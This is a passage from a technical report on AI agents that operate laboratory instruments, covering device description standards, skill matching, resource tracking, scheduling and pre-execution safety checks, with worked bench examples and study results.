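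The agent can then control the device through the Model Context Protocol, a command line or code files. A code file can run the devices for hours, or faster than a language model can reason, without the agent checking every step. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, watched the beam through a camera and repeated this until it could write a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

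Enforced limits matter most while such a script runs unattended. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that QuEra Computing, an early user, says the hardware interface enforces declared bounds independently of the model. If so, a limit holds even when the agent misreads the file.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how a sentence in a tag becomes a numerical limit that the driver enforces. A tag that reads "keep below 75 °C" may only inform the agent, in which case it is no stronger than an instruction in a prompt. An operator can check this by disconnecting the heater's power, requesting 76 °C and seeing whether the driver refuses.

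Anthropic had not published the specification when the preview opened, so outsiders could not use it to settle the matter. noze's technical review, *Model Hardware Standard*, found no official repository, licence, written security model or conformance suite (a set of tests that shows whether a driver follows the standard) on 29 August 2026. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* adds that Anthropic had not announced a firm date for open-sourcing the standard or a plan for governing it.

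### SiLA 2 and the criticism of it

Laboratories already had a common language for instruments in SiLA 2, an open standard governed by the SiLA Consortium. It has existed since 2018, and noze found that developers were still updating its code in August 2026. Self-driving laboratories also use it. Zhu and colleagues describe a search for laser materials across sites in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka, run on an orchestrator that controls devices through SiLA 2.

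A SiLA 2 device offers features, which group related commands and properties. A command makes the device do something, and a property is a value that other software can read. The developer blog mcroissant (2020) shows part of a feature definition for an automated storage unit. The definition is a structured text file that gives the feature's version, originator and category, then an identifier, a display name and a plain-English description. UniteLabs, which sells connectors based on SiLA 2, says every connector has the same structure, so someone who has learned one can work with the rest.

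Zhu and colleagues argue that SiLA 2 suits software that sends commands chosen in advance, but not an agent that works out its actions from a goal. They say its device descriptions are fixed when the device is designed, it cannot express physical safety limits or hazard classes, and it has no way to reserve a device for exclusive use. They propose a protocol that would run on top of SiLA 2 and add what they say is missing, so they have an interest in finding gaps.

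SiLA's repository contradicts the claim about exclusive use, at least as stated. In *FEATURE-LockingController* (2021), a contributor requests a feature for locking devices, because many can handle only one command at a time, and points to existing implementations in C# and Java. SiLA_python's *WIP* (2021), a proposed change to the Python code, adds an example of using a LockController feature. Developers were therefore working on exclusive control more than four years before the criticism appeared.

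A lock may still offer less than the reservation Zhu and colleagues have in mind. In LAP, an agent leases the device for a limited time. The lease lapses if the agent crashes and stops renewing it, and it can also cap the total cost of the work. SLAS, a professional society for laboratory automation, describes SiLA 2 as a standard with core and extendable features, so an operator needs to check whether a particular device offers the lock.

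The two repository entries cover only locking, so they do not resolve the complaint about physical limits. A manufacturer can at least mention a limit in a feature's description, but a written limit is weaker than one that software enforces. The operator can again test an individual device by requesting a forbidden value under safe conditions.

According to the noze review, Anthropic's standard is new because its device description is written for a model to read and includes the safety limits. SiLA 2 files also contain plain-language descriptions that a model can read. The two probably differ only in degree, depending on how much practical knowledge people put into the file.

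### Descriptions that are wrong or out of date

Suppose a technician replaces the bench's 250 ml reactor vessel with a 100 ml one and nobody updates the reference file. The driver still enforces the old limit of 200 ml, so the vessel can overflow even though every software check passes. A separate level switch would stop the pump only if someone had fitted it at the right height for the new vessel.

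LAP requires a laboratory to sign each device description digitally. The signature lets an agent detect a forgery or later tampering, but it does not ensure that the description is accurate. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine laboratory may understate a hazard or overstate a limit, through negligence or to avoid tiresome approvals. They propose that the wider community set minimum safety classes for each type of instrument, and that outside parties check that devices enforce their declared limits.

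Smaller mistakes, such as a careless method name in a driver's code, can also give an agent a misleading label. UniteLabs documents a development kit that derives the identifier of a command or property from the method's name, unless the developer specifies a different one.

Even a correct file describes only what the device can do in general. It may list stirring as one of the reactor's functions, but it won't show that the stirrer jammed this morning. LAP therefore has separate requests for the description and the device's current state, and it requires the device to reject a task if its calibration has expired. An operator could put an expiry date on the whole description and have someone check the description after every repair, change of parts or software update.

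### From scoring skills to finding the missing ones

A perfect description of a robot arm does not show how often an agent can use it to remove a cap. SayCan, a robot planner that Ichter, Brohan, Chebotar and colleagues described in *Do as I can, not as I say* (2023), is the usual starting point for this problem. The robot has a fixed list of skills, and for each skill *k* the planner calculates

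score(*k*) = P(*k* is a useful next step, given the instruction) × P(*k* succeeds, given the current state)

A language model supplies the first probability. The second comes from a value function, a network trained on the robot's experience to estimate a skill's chance of success from the robot's current observations. The robot performs the highest-scoring skill, and the planner then scores the list of skills again.

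Suppose the bench's arm is holding a plate when a chemist asks it to open a vial. The language model gives "remove the cap" a relevance of 0.8, but the chance of success with a full gripper is only 0.1, so the action scores 0.08 (0.8 × 0.1). "Put down the plate" has a relevance of 0.2 and a 0.95 chance of success, so it scores 0.19. The arm puts down the plate first, although it would have tried to remove the cap if it had used only the language model's relevance scores.

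The score ranks skills but doesn't show whether the best one is good enough. If every skill has a 10% chance of success, one still ranks first, so a safe system also needs a threshold below which it stops or asks for guidance. The score also doesn't account for permission. Heating a flammable solvent could score highly because it is relevant and almost certain to succeed, even if it isn't allowed.

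Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BioAgent*, apply capability matching to a whole laboratory protocol carried out by a two-armed robot. Their system breaks the protocol into ordered requirements, each listing an operation, the objects involved, the required outcome, and any preconditions and limits on timing or materials. After a person reviews these requirements, the system compares them with a library of validated skills. If no single skill meets a requirement, the system looks for a combination that does, and anything still unmatched is a gap. In plate washing, for example, the robot could already pick up the plate and remove liquid, so it only needed to be taught the tilting movement.

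When BioAgent lacks a skill, it can replay a recorded movement, adapt that movement to where the objects are now, use a vision-language-action model or send an instrument command. If none of these is enough, a person demonstrates the movement by remote control. A new skill must succeed in at least 60% of practice trials before the robot tries it within the full sequence. Skills that also pass in the full sequence are added to the library with a record of their version, the evidence for them and the conditions they cover.

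Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two tasks. The robot first had to add a pretreatment liquid to a plate and load the plate into an incubator. Later, it had to retrieve and wash a plate.

| | Pretreatment | Washing |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the sequence | 20 | 31 |
| Different skills needed | 20 | 24 |
| Skills reused unchanged | 0 | 17 |
| Skills revised | 0 | 2 |
| New skills | 20 | 5 |
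| Accepted demonstrations | 180 | 54 |
| Human participation | 360 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Complete runs without recovery | 27 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Complete runs with recovery | 33 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The system flagged seven gaps before the washing task, and a reference check confirmed all seven. Two were skills the robot already had but that needed revision, so a skill with a matching name in the library may not work in a new sequence. The teaching time saved depends on how similar the protocols are. These two share 19 of 25 skills, and an unrelated protocol would probably need more teaching.

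Zhang and colleagues also tested each of the 25 skills 50 times with recovery switched off. Success rates ranged from 84% to 100%, with an average of 96.9%. Three competing systems that the researchers adapted to the same robot averaged between 41% and 54%. If each step independently succeeded at BioAgent's average rate, about 53% of 20-step runs and 37% of 31-step runs would finish. The robot actually finished 54% and 40%. This is a rough calculation, because the tasks use different mixtures of skills, but the compounding of small error rates across steps could alone account for most of the failures.

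Seventeen skills succeeded in all 50 trials, but at 95% confidence that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. In the earlier example of an irreplaceable sample, each step had to fail no more than about once in 2,000 attempts. Demonstrating that rate for one skill at the same confidence would take about 6,000 consecutive successes. An agent's record should therefore include the number of trials and the materials used, which a label such as "validated" omits.

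A reliable skill may also be the wrong one to use, for example when repeating a half-finished liquid transfer would invalidate the experiment. BioAgent tries to learn a skill if it's missing, and tries to restore a precondition if it's unmet. It ends the run if it confirms that the experiment is no longer valid.

### Assuming instead of asking

Good descriptions of equipment do not supply the details a person leaves out of a request. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) tests an agent that turns short requests into laboratory protocols. The agent receives specifications of the available devices and tasks, and orchestration software checks its drafts for errors such as missing devices and out-of-range values. The tests used simulated laboratories, so the results cover planning but not physical work.

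The agent was good at choosing equipment from written descriptions. In ten attempts at a protocol for weighing a vial, it picked the right devices each time and ignored distractors such as a centrifuge and a hot plate. Across four colour-mixing requests, 63 of its 65 first drafts needed no correction.

Angelopoulos and colleagues report that most errors arose because the agent made assumptions instead of asking the scientist. In the weighing protocol, it assumed that the balance did not need zeroing. If a balance shows 0.3 grams with nothing on it, every weight it reports is 0.3 grams too high. A protocol that omits zeroing still passes validation, because each device exists and each value is in range. The paper counts all ten weighing protocols as correct, so its score apparently did not penalise the missing step.

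A request to optimise a crystallisation process led to a similar problem. The agent optimised only yield, although the original laboratory had also optimised purity and the rejection of impurities, and it varied a shaking speed that the laboratory had kept constant. When the researchers gave the agent a tool for asking up to ten questions, it noticed that the request did not specify the objectives and asked about them before writing the protocol. The paper gives this as an example and does not report how often the agent asked when it should have.

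LAP handles vague requests in a similar way. If someone asks an X-ray instrument to "scan this sample", the software returns questions about the missing settings, with suggested options where it can. When it fills in a value itself, such as taking a "fine" step to mean 0.01 degrees, it lists the value as an assumption for the agent to confirm before anything moves.

### When to proceed, ask or decline

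These findings suggest a procedure that an operator can give the agent. The agent should first check for reasons to decline, so that it does not question a chemist about work that cannot run.

1. Decline if the device cannot perform the action, the operator has not allowed it, or repeating it would invalidate the experiment. Explain which limit applies and offer an alternative, but do not run the alternative without agreement.
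2. Ask if a missing detail could change the result, use up something scarce or lead to an action that cannot be undone. Also ask if the relevant skill has too few successful trials with similar materials, or if the device description has expired.
3. Otherwise, proceed, and record every default value used.

The software around the model should also enforce the device limits and permissions, because a model that misreads them may carry out a request it should decline.

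Suppose a chemist using the illustrative bench types, "Heat the tissue extract to 78 °C, sample it often and cap the vials." The heater can reach 78 °C, but the highest request allowed is 75 °C, so the agent declines that part and offers 75 °C. It shouldn't run at 75 °C without telling the chemist, who would then receive results from a different experiment from the one requested.

The chemist accepts 75 °C. The agent asks whether "often" means every five minutes, which would take twelve vials an hour, or every ten, which would take six. Its record for capping shows 46 successes in 50 trials, all with vials of water. Because the extract is irreplaceable, the agent asks the chemist to cap these vials by hand. The chemist has not given a stirring speed, so the agent uses the laboratory's approved default for this procedure and records the value.

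Asking questions can also delay the work. In QuEra's trial of Anthropic's standard, the agent sometimes left experiments paused overnight while it waited for confirmation. For example, if a guess has a 10% chance of ruining a 200-dollar plate, it costs 20 dollars on average, far more than a minute of a chemist's time. But if nobody can answer for six hours and machine time costs 10 dollars an hour, waiting costs 60 dollars and guessing is cheaper. This comparison does not apply to the tissue extract or to anything that could injure someone. It also depends on the 10% estimate, which the agent may get wrong, so the operator should decide beforehand which choices always need an answer. The agent can then ask its questions together before the run begins, while the chemist is still there.

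## Tracking materials, consumables and machine time

An agent can clarify every vague detail with a chemist and still start a run without enough supplies to finish it. This report uses "resource awareness" to mean an agent's correct knowledge of the materials, consumables, machine time and budget that remain, and of what an action will use. It covers amounts that change as the work goes on, such as the solvent left in a bottle. Fixed limits, such as how much liquid the reactor can hold, fall under capability awareness.

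Robotics papers often use "resource-aware" to refer to computing time rather than physical supplies. In *When Should a Robot Think?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that decides at each step whether a robot should act at once or first consult a language model. It can allow no calls, one call of up to 256 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), or two calls of up to 512 tokens each. In a simulated benchmark, the controller cut the language model's running time by more than 60% compared with full reasoning, with similar task success. Slow answers matter in a laboratory too, since a mixture may go on reacting while the agent thinks, but limiting token use does not prevent a robot from running out of supplies such as pipette tips.

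### What the record should contain

*Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (McDannald, Tisaranni and Joress, 2026) defines consumables as items that a job uses once, at least within one campaign (a series of experiments with a single goal). Its examples are chemicals, sample containers and pipette tips. An agent also has to track things that a job occupies without using up, such as a shared instrument, and things that a job fills, such as a waste bottle. The record for the illustrative bench might look like this.

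| Resource | What to record | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Liquids | Volume, concentration and the amount the tips cannot reach | The liquid handler draws air and the log shows a full dose |
| Pipette tips | Which rack positions hold clean tips | A used tip contaminates a stock bottle |
| Samples | When preparation began and how long the sample stays valid | The agent measures a sample that has degraded |
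| Instruments | Current user, bookings, and warm-up and cooling times | Two experiments need the reactor at once |
| Wear | Cycles since the last service, and the calibration's expiry date | A worn pump delivers less than the log shows |
| Waste | Free space and contents of each bottle | The bottle overflows in the middle of a run |
| Budget | Money and approved runs that remain | The campaign ends before the deciding experiment |

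The total amount in a container is more than the agent can plan to use. For example, if a bottle holds 50 ml, but the pipette tips cannot reach the last 5 ml and another experiment has reserved 20 ml, the agent can use only 25 ml.

The record also needs a correct starting point, which software often cannot supply. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a flow-chemistry platform that will not start until a technician on site has certified the position of each vial. Without such a check, an agent may subtract every tip it uses and still have the wrong count, if the rack was half empty when somebody loaded it.

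### VERID, a digital twin that outlasts each program

A digital twin is a software model of equipment that is updated to match the equipment's real state. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a digital twin that Google built for a liquid handler, a plate reader and a small robot arm. VERID extends PyLabRobot, an open-source package that tracks volumes and tips, but only in the memory of a single script. VERID stores this record on a server, so it persists between programs and through hardware faults.

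The twin represents everything on the deck as a tree. A plate contains wells, and the twin records each well's position, shape and contents, including the liquid's identity, volume and height. The tree also records spatial relations, such as a lid blocking access to a plate. Because the twin stores each container's shape, it can convert a volume into a liquid height, which determines how far a pipette tip has to descend.

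An agent uses the twin through a few software tools. One returns the current state, such as the volume and height of the liquid in well C3, or which tips and reagent troughs have enough left for the next step. Another copies the twin and tests a proposed program on the copy. A third repeats the test against the live state, in case something has changed, and then sends the program to the machines. Each program covers one stage of a protocol, such as a dilution series, and must pass the simulation before anything moves.

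The simulated run tracks liquid volumes, tips and time. For example, if a program moves 50 µl from a trough into each of eight wells, the simulator subtracts 400 µl from the trough, adds 50 µl to each well, marks the tips as used and advances the clock. It rejects the program if the trough holds too little, a well would overflow or the clean tips have run out. It also skips through incubation times, so an agent can compare several versions of a long protocol without waiting or using any reagent.

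During real runs, VERID saves the twin's state before, during and after each program, and lines it up with video, instrument readings and a log of every command. This comparison matters because the twin's volumes are calculated. If a tip delivers 45 µl when the program called for 50, the twin's count is wrong until somebody measures the difference. A balance can catch such errors early. McDannald and colleagues describe a platform that weighs each ingredient as it goes into the vial.

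### Four dyes and a trough that was too short

Delley and colleagues tested VERID with food dyes and water, using an agent running on a preview version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In their second case study, the agent had to dilute four concentrated dyes to specified colour strengths. Each needed a final volume of 12 ml in a trough that held 15.7 ml.

The trough has room for 15.7 ml, so 12 ml of stock can be diluted in it by a factor of at most 1.31. The uncertainty about the stocks' strength was larger than that, and a stock at twice the target strength would have to be diluted to 24 ml. Pouring in 12 ml and adding water until the colour was right could therefore have overfilled the trough. The agent worked this out before the run and chose to measure each dye's concentration first, remove the surplus and then dilute the rest.

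The agent then proposed lowering all eight of the liquid handler's tips into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because the tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long. Tracking volumes alone would not have revealed this collision. In the same turn, the agent switched to mixing with seven tips, which span 63.0 mm, and sampling with four at a time.

A communication failure interrupted the run on the fourth dye. The twin had recorded the completed steps, including the dilutions of the first three dyes, so the system resumed from the fault without repeating them.

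The results were still wrong. Readings from the eighth tip were 28 to 47% lower than the others, which suggested that it was drawing too little. The agent stopped the protocol and designed a test. All eight tips delivered almost equal amounts when dry. Tip 8 again read about 28% low after tips 1 to 7 had been used to mix the trough, but the low reading moved to tip 1 when tips 2 to 8 were used instead.

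The dry tip had therefore been correct, and the other seven had delivered too much. Mixing had coated their inner walls with concentrated dye, which later washed into the wells and added 4.9 µl to a 12 µl transfer, or about 41%. A count based on commands would show 12 µl for every tip. The seven-tip workaround may have helped, since eight tips that had all mixed the dye would have been wrong by similar amounts. A human operator decided which problems the agent should accept and which it should try to solve.

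### Whether to restart or resume

Suppose the example liquid handler starts with a full rack of 96 tips. Its protocol has 11 transfers, each using 8 fresh tips, and the machine stops after the fifth.

| | Tips |
|---|---|
| In the rack at the start | 96 |
| Used in five transfers | 40 |
| Left | 56 |
| Needed to restart all 11 transfers | 88 |
| Needed to resume with the last six | 48 |

The remaining 56 tips are enough to resume, with 8 left over, but 32 too few to restart. An agent whose count resets to 96 after a fault would wrongly calculate that it had enough to restart. It would then run out after the seventh transfer of the second attempt and spoil another plate.

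Even if enough tips remain, the samples must still be valid. Samples that have to reach the plate reader within 60 minutes of the first transfer will arrive 10 minutes late if the protocol takes 40 minutes and the stoppage lasted 30. The agent should then ask for a new rack and plate. If the machine stopped during the sixth transfer, after picking up its tips, the 48 clean tips left are exactly enough to repeat that transfer and finish, provided that no liquid has already gone into its wells. The tips must also be in complete columns of eight, or the liquid handler cannot pick them up together.

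The same arithmetic is useful before the run. If each transfer works 99% of the time, there is about a 90% chance that all 11 succeed. If the agent has eight spare tips and can safely repeat one failed transfer, the chance of completing all 11 rises to about 99.4%. A protocol that needed all 96 tips would leave no spares, so the agent should ask for a second rack before it starts.

### Reserving and scheduling instruments

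Machine time needs stricter bookkeeping than pipette tips because two tasks can claim the same machine at the same moment. McDannald and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology prevent this with mutexes, software markers that only one task can hold at a time. Every component has a mutex, and a heater block with four positions has five, one for each position and one for the whole block.

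To heat a vial, a task first takes the marker for a free position and then the marker for the robot arm. Once the arm has placed the vial, the task keeps the position but releases the arm so that other tasks can use it during the reaction. When the reaction ends, the task takes the arm again, removes the vial and releases both markers.

The order in which a task takes the markers matters because two tasks can block each other. Suppose one task on the illustrative bench takes the arm and then waits for the reactor, while another has a vial in the reactor and needs the arm to lift it out. Neither task can continue. McDannald and colleagues avoid this by requiring a task to confirm that its sample is ready, then reserve the station, and finally reserve the arm.

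A crashed task may never release its markers. The instrument leases that Zhu and colleagues propose would expire in that case, but that would free only the booking. A vial may still be in the reactor, so the software should check that the position is empty before assigning it again.

Reservations prevent conflicts but don't find an efficient order of work. McDannald and colleagues use constraint programming to find one. A solver looks for start times that satisfy every stated rule, including several that follow from the physics of the equipment, and that finish the whole batch as early as possible. Their platform makes metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystalline materials, and a single sample can take a couple of days.

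| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Vials that share a centrifuge run must start together | The arm cannot easily add a vial while the centrifuge spins |
| Heating must start within 4 minutes of dispensing | Mixed ingredients should not stand waiting |
| Reactions that overlap on a heater block must share a temperature | The four positions have no separate temperature control |
| Those reactions must also end together | Opening one pressurised position is dangerous, so the whole block has to cool first |
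| The cooler of two successive reactions on a block goes first | The blocks have no active cooling |

The solver took about 28 seconds on a 24-core computer to find a schedule for 16 samples with three washes each. When the researchers added 8 more samples partway through, it found a new schedule in 1.4 seconds. Because real tasks run early or late, the platform keeps the planned order and some of the intervals, but starts each task when the previous one has finished and the equipment is free, rather than exactly at its planned time.

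Other delays belong in the schedule. The scheduler in *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) allows for warm-up, cooling, stabilisation, expiring calibrations and maintenance. If a device falls behind, the software can pause or reorder tasks, or move them to another suitable device.

McDannald and colleagues point out that their scheduler treats all experiments as equally valuable. The time an experiment adds also depends on what runs beside it. A fourth vial at 60 °C adds little time if three others are already heating at that temperature, but the same vial at 90 °C may need a block of its own. Starting 24 samples at once produces data faster than starting 8, but the later samples may turn out to be poor choices once the first results arrive. They leave this trade-off as an open problem.

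### Expected cost and actual cost

Money, reagents and machine hours have no fixed exchange rate, so a single budget figure can hide a shortage of any one of them. *CADAQUES* (Bravo-Abad, 2026), a software framework for autonomous experiments, keeps separate balances for elapsed time, computing hours, money and tokens. It admits a new query only if the query's expected use of each limited resource fits within that resource's balance. A laboratory could add balances for pipette tips and reagents.

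The framework records the resources each query is expected to use before it runs and the resources it actually used afterwards. It also counts the planner's own computing time. In one test, Bravo-Abad deliberately kept an estimate made on a different computer, and the median query took about 7.5 times as long as expected. An agent relying on that estimate would have planned far more queries than it had time to run. A lab bench might have a smaller version of this problem if the plan allows 8 tips per transfer but transfers use 9 on average because some tips don't seat properly.

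The materials and machine time a task uses are known only after it is done, so the last task can exceed the limit. An operator should therefore set aside whatever the equipment needs to reach a safe state, such as the solvent for rinsing the reactor, and keep it out of the agent's budget.

A limit also has to count all the relevant use. In the chromatography campaign in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, a researcher approved 20 injections (measurement runs). About 20 minutes later, the researcher raised the limit to 30 by editing the campaign record directly, because the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign. The agent used 20 injections, but the instrument made 32 in total. The limit did not count the 11 made before approval or the one solvent blank. This matters little when the sample is plentiful, but an agent working with a scarce sample could use up the vial while staying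 within its limit.

### Choosing experiments that are worth their cost

Even a perfect inventory does not show which experiment deserves the last plate. King gives a formula for the ideal choice when several hypotheses *H* could explain the evidence:

V(*H*) = minₑ [ *c*(*e*) + Σₒ P(*o* | *e*, *H*) V(*H*ₑ,ₒ) ]

V(*H*) is the lowest expected cost of finding the right hypothesis in the set *H*. Experiment *e* costs *c*(*e*) and may produce outcome *o*, which leaves a smaller set of hypotheses, *H*ₑ,ₒ. In the formula, the best experiment has the lowest sum of its own cost and the expected cost of the work that follows. V is zero when there is nothing left to distinguish.

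Suppose a low yield in the lab has eight equally likely causes. A 10-dollar test checks one cause, and a 12-dollar test shows which half of the remaining causes contains the right one. Using only the cheaper test takes 4.375 tests on average and costs about 44 dollars. Following the formula means running the 12-dollar test twice, which leaves two causes, and then the 10-dollar test once, for a total of 34 dollars.

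Finding the cheapest complete plan is generally too hard to compute for realistic numbers of experiments, so working systems look only one or a few steps ahead. King reports that his group's 2004 Robot Scientist chose experiments about as well as people did, and much more efficiently than choosing at random or always taking the cheapest. In the more recent *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, an agent chose which of 28 chemical reactions to measure, using replayed results from stored data. It reached the highest-yielding reaction at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. The test covered a single plate of known chemistry, so the saving elsewhere could be quite different.

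An agent may also have to choose between a cheap, rough measurement and an expensive, precise one. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) proposes an agent that predicts the expensive result from the cheap one, estimates the uncertainty of its prediction, and orders the expensive measurement only when that uncertainty is high. For example, a quick hardness test can predict the tensile strength of metals within one alloy family. The prediction fails if hidden pores cause the metal to break, because a hardness test does not detect them.

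Hur and Lee have published only a proposal, with a planned evaluation and no results. The method could also fail without warning. For example, an agent that has never seen a porous sample may be confident but wrong about it. Running the expensive test on a random share of the confident cases would help reveal such errors.

Bravo-Abad did test a simpler version, on a simulated physics problem with a limit of ten seconds of computing per run. One strategy used fast, noisy queries over the whole range for half the time, then precise queries near the best result. Its largest error in ten runs was 0.098. A strategy that used only precise queries had errors above 0.3 in four of ten runs, because it had time for too few queries to cover the range. Using only fast queries gave almost the same median error as the mixed strategy, so the evidence for broad coverage is stronger than the evidence for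 mixing the two types of query.

### One plate, one allowance of tips

The third VERID case study tested how well an agent uses fixed supplies on real equipment. An automated system prepared four mixtures, each made from two unknown dyes, and supplied four pure dyes for comparison. The agent had to work out what each mixture contained using one 96-well plate, a limited number of tips and an overhead colour camera. Some agents had to commit the whole plate to a single design, while others could use part of it, look at the images and plan again.

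Delley and colleagues scored each answer by its distance from the true composition, in thousandths of a nat (a unit of information), so a perfect answer scores zero. By their formula, an answer that gave equal shares of all four dyes for an even mixture of two would score about 204 if it had the right total concentration.

| | Whole plate at once | Plate used in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge 1 | 205 | 85 |
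| Challenge 2A | 142 | 307 |
| Challenge 2B, with notes from 2A | 162 | 58 |

Working in stages helped in two of the three challenges but hurt in Challenge 2A, where the agent's error rose from 247 to 307 over four rounds. In its later rounds, the agent added concentrated dye to unknown wells in volumes too small to pipette accurately, and the dye overloaded the camera's red channel. The agent noticed both problems from inconsistencies in its data and recorded limits for future runs. Agents in these challenges also learned to leave a minimum volume in each source well, because drawing from nearly empty wells introduced air bubbles.

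The next agent received those notes but none of the answers. It used a few wells for a rough survey, then the rest for dilution series of the most likely dye pairs. Its error fell from 137 after the first round to 58 after the second. The improvement probably wasn't due to easier mixtures, since the agents that committed the whole plate at once did slightly worse on 2B than on 2A. However, each challenge had only four mixtures, and the trial did not test whether an agent can manage samples that spoil, because dye solutions barely age.

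### Measuring under a budget in simulation

*MaD Physics* (Jain, Bennani and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar skill with a simulated benchmark from Google DeepMind. An agent observes a physical system, such as a group of moving particles, and chooses when to measure, what to measure and how precisely. Each measurement returns the true value plus a random error with standard deviation *σ*, which the agent selects. A smaller *σ* uses more of a fixed budget *B*. When the budget runs out, the agent must predict the system's later behaviour. Many of the tests alter the laws of physics, so recalling textbook physics is not enough.

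The researchers tested four Gemini models with a basic prompt and with one that set out a systematic strategy for gathering data. The figures below are for moving particles. An error of 1 means a typical prediction was wrong by the full diagonal of the space.

| Model | Normal physics, basic prompt | Normal physics, strategy prompt | Two altered laws, basic prompt | Two altered laws, strategy prompt |
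|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 6.61 | 48.32 | 1,241.11 | 964.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.97 | 7.93 | 198.69 | 23.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.93 | 0.67 | 38.72 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The strategy prompt greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions but made the weakest model worse under normal physics. Even the best result, 0.29, is an error of more than a quarter of the diagonal. Each figure comes from only three starting conditions, and all four models are older than the one in the dye trials. The score also combines two skills, choosing measurements and drawing conclusions from them, and an agent can do the first well but fail at the second. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) instead takes its tasks from published experiments. In each of its six campaigns, an agent has a limited budget and must both select experiments and rank candidates it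 has not tested.

### When a missing result looks like a bad one

How an agent records failures affects which experiments it runs next. Möller and colleagues asked an agent to find a mixture of ethanol and detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65°. The agent used Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that chooses each experiment based on the results so far. Its program first allowed up to 60% ethanol, although the stock concentrations and well size limited the real maximum to about 50%. When the optimiser selected 60%, the program recorded the impossible experiment as an angle of 180°, the worst possible result.

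The next eight suggested mixtures all contained less than 20% ethanol. Two later measurements, at 30 to 36%, failed because a light had shifted, and the program again recorded 180°. These mixtures were close to the best found so far, so the false results steered the search away from the most promising region.

The agent eventually identified the mistake and proposed treating failed measurements as missing. With the operator's approval, it started a new campaign from the 18 valid results, so nobody had to repeat an experiment. It reached 67.8° with the last experiment that time allowed. The agent concluded that these two ingredients probably could not reach 65°, and recommended repeating the measurements and changing the formulation before continuing the search.

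## Checking a plan before it reaches the equipment

A simple range check would have stopped the impossible ethanol mixture that misled Möller and colleagues' agent in its search. Such a check takes a fraction of a second and uses no reagents. Other mistakes are harder to find, so a plan usually has to pass several checks, starting with those that need the least time and material.

### Six checks, from cheap to costly

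A format check confirms that every command has the parts its driver expects, such as a device, an action and a value. A range check compares each value, in the correct unit, with the device's limits. Fixed rules cover relations between steps or devices. For example, a door must be open before an arm goes through it. A simulation gate is a simulated run that a plan must pass before the software sends it to the equipment. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets a written requirement in every situation that a model of the equipment allows. Finally, a person reads the plan. The errors below are illustrative.

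| Check | An error it catches on the bench | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A command to heat names no vessel | The command names the wrong vessel |
| Units and ranges | A target of 140, meant in °F, goes to a reactor that uses °C | The target is 60 °C, but the chemist wanted 40 °C |
| Fixed rules | The heater starts before the stirrer | Every step obeys the rules, but the tips run out |
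| Simulation | The tips run out, or the arm's path crosses the pipetting head | The mixture foams, which the simulator does not model |
| Formal proof | A rare order of signals leaves the arm moving with the door open | A hazard that nobody wrote down as a requirement |
| Human review | The experiment cannot answer the chemist's question | One stirring speed is missing from a long list of steps |

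Running the fastest checks first saves time because the plans they reject skip the slower ones. Suppose a range check takes almost no time and rejects 10% of plans, a simulation takes 30 seconds and rejects 20% of the rest, and a person needs 10 minutes to read each remaining plan. Checking a plan then takes an average of 0.9 × 30 + 0.72 × 600 seconds, or just under 8 minutes. If the person read every plan first, each would take at least 10 minutes.

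Several checks can share one mistake. For example, if an outdated device description still gives the volume of the old reactor vessel, the range check and the simulator will both use the wrong volume. At least one check should therefore use separate information, such as a technician's inspection of the vessel.

### CRUTD and the limits of rollback

*Safe-SDL* arranges most of these checks into a sequence called CRUTD (create, read, undergo, test, do), with a confirmation at the end. A lab request to add 5 ml of reagent and heat the mixture to 75 °C would go through the sequence as follows.

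1. Create: the agent submits the request, and the software logs it with the agent's reasoning.
2. Read and lock: the software reserves the reactor and liquid handler, then records the current sensor readings.
3. Undergo simulation: a digital twin follows the whole path to the target, since a mixture that ends at 75 °C may pass 80 °C on the way.
4. Test: the software compares the simulated path with the limits, allowing for uncertainty in the model.
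5. Do: the equipment carries out the commands, and the software aborts if the readings depart too far from the prediction.
6. Confirm: the software checks that the equipment has reached the intended state and releases the reservations.

The sequence borrows from database transactions, which group several changes into one unit. In a bank transfer, either the money leaves one account and arrives in the other, or neither balance changes. A transaction should have four properties: atomicity (all of it happens or none does), consistency (the result obeys the rules), isolation (simultaneous transactions do not interfere) and durability (a completed change survives a crash). *Safe-SDL* treats physical operations as atomic in the same sense and says that a failure during testing or execution leads to "appropriate rollback".

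Three of the properties carry over reasonably well. Testing against the limits provides consistency, reservations provide isolation from other software (though not from a technician who reaches in), and a permanent log provides durability. Atomicity holds only until the fifth step. Before that step, nothing has moved, so the software can cancel the request and release the reactor. Once reagent has entered the vessel, no command can remove it.

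Treating an abort as a rollback can be dangerous. Suppose the pump stops after adding 2.5 ml and the software restores the record it saved in the second step. The record now shows no reagent in the reactor, so a retry adds another 5 ml and the reactor holds 7.5 ml. After a physical failure, the software has to record what has happened and plan from there.

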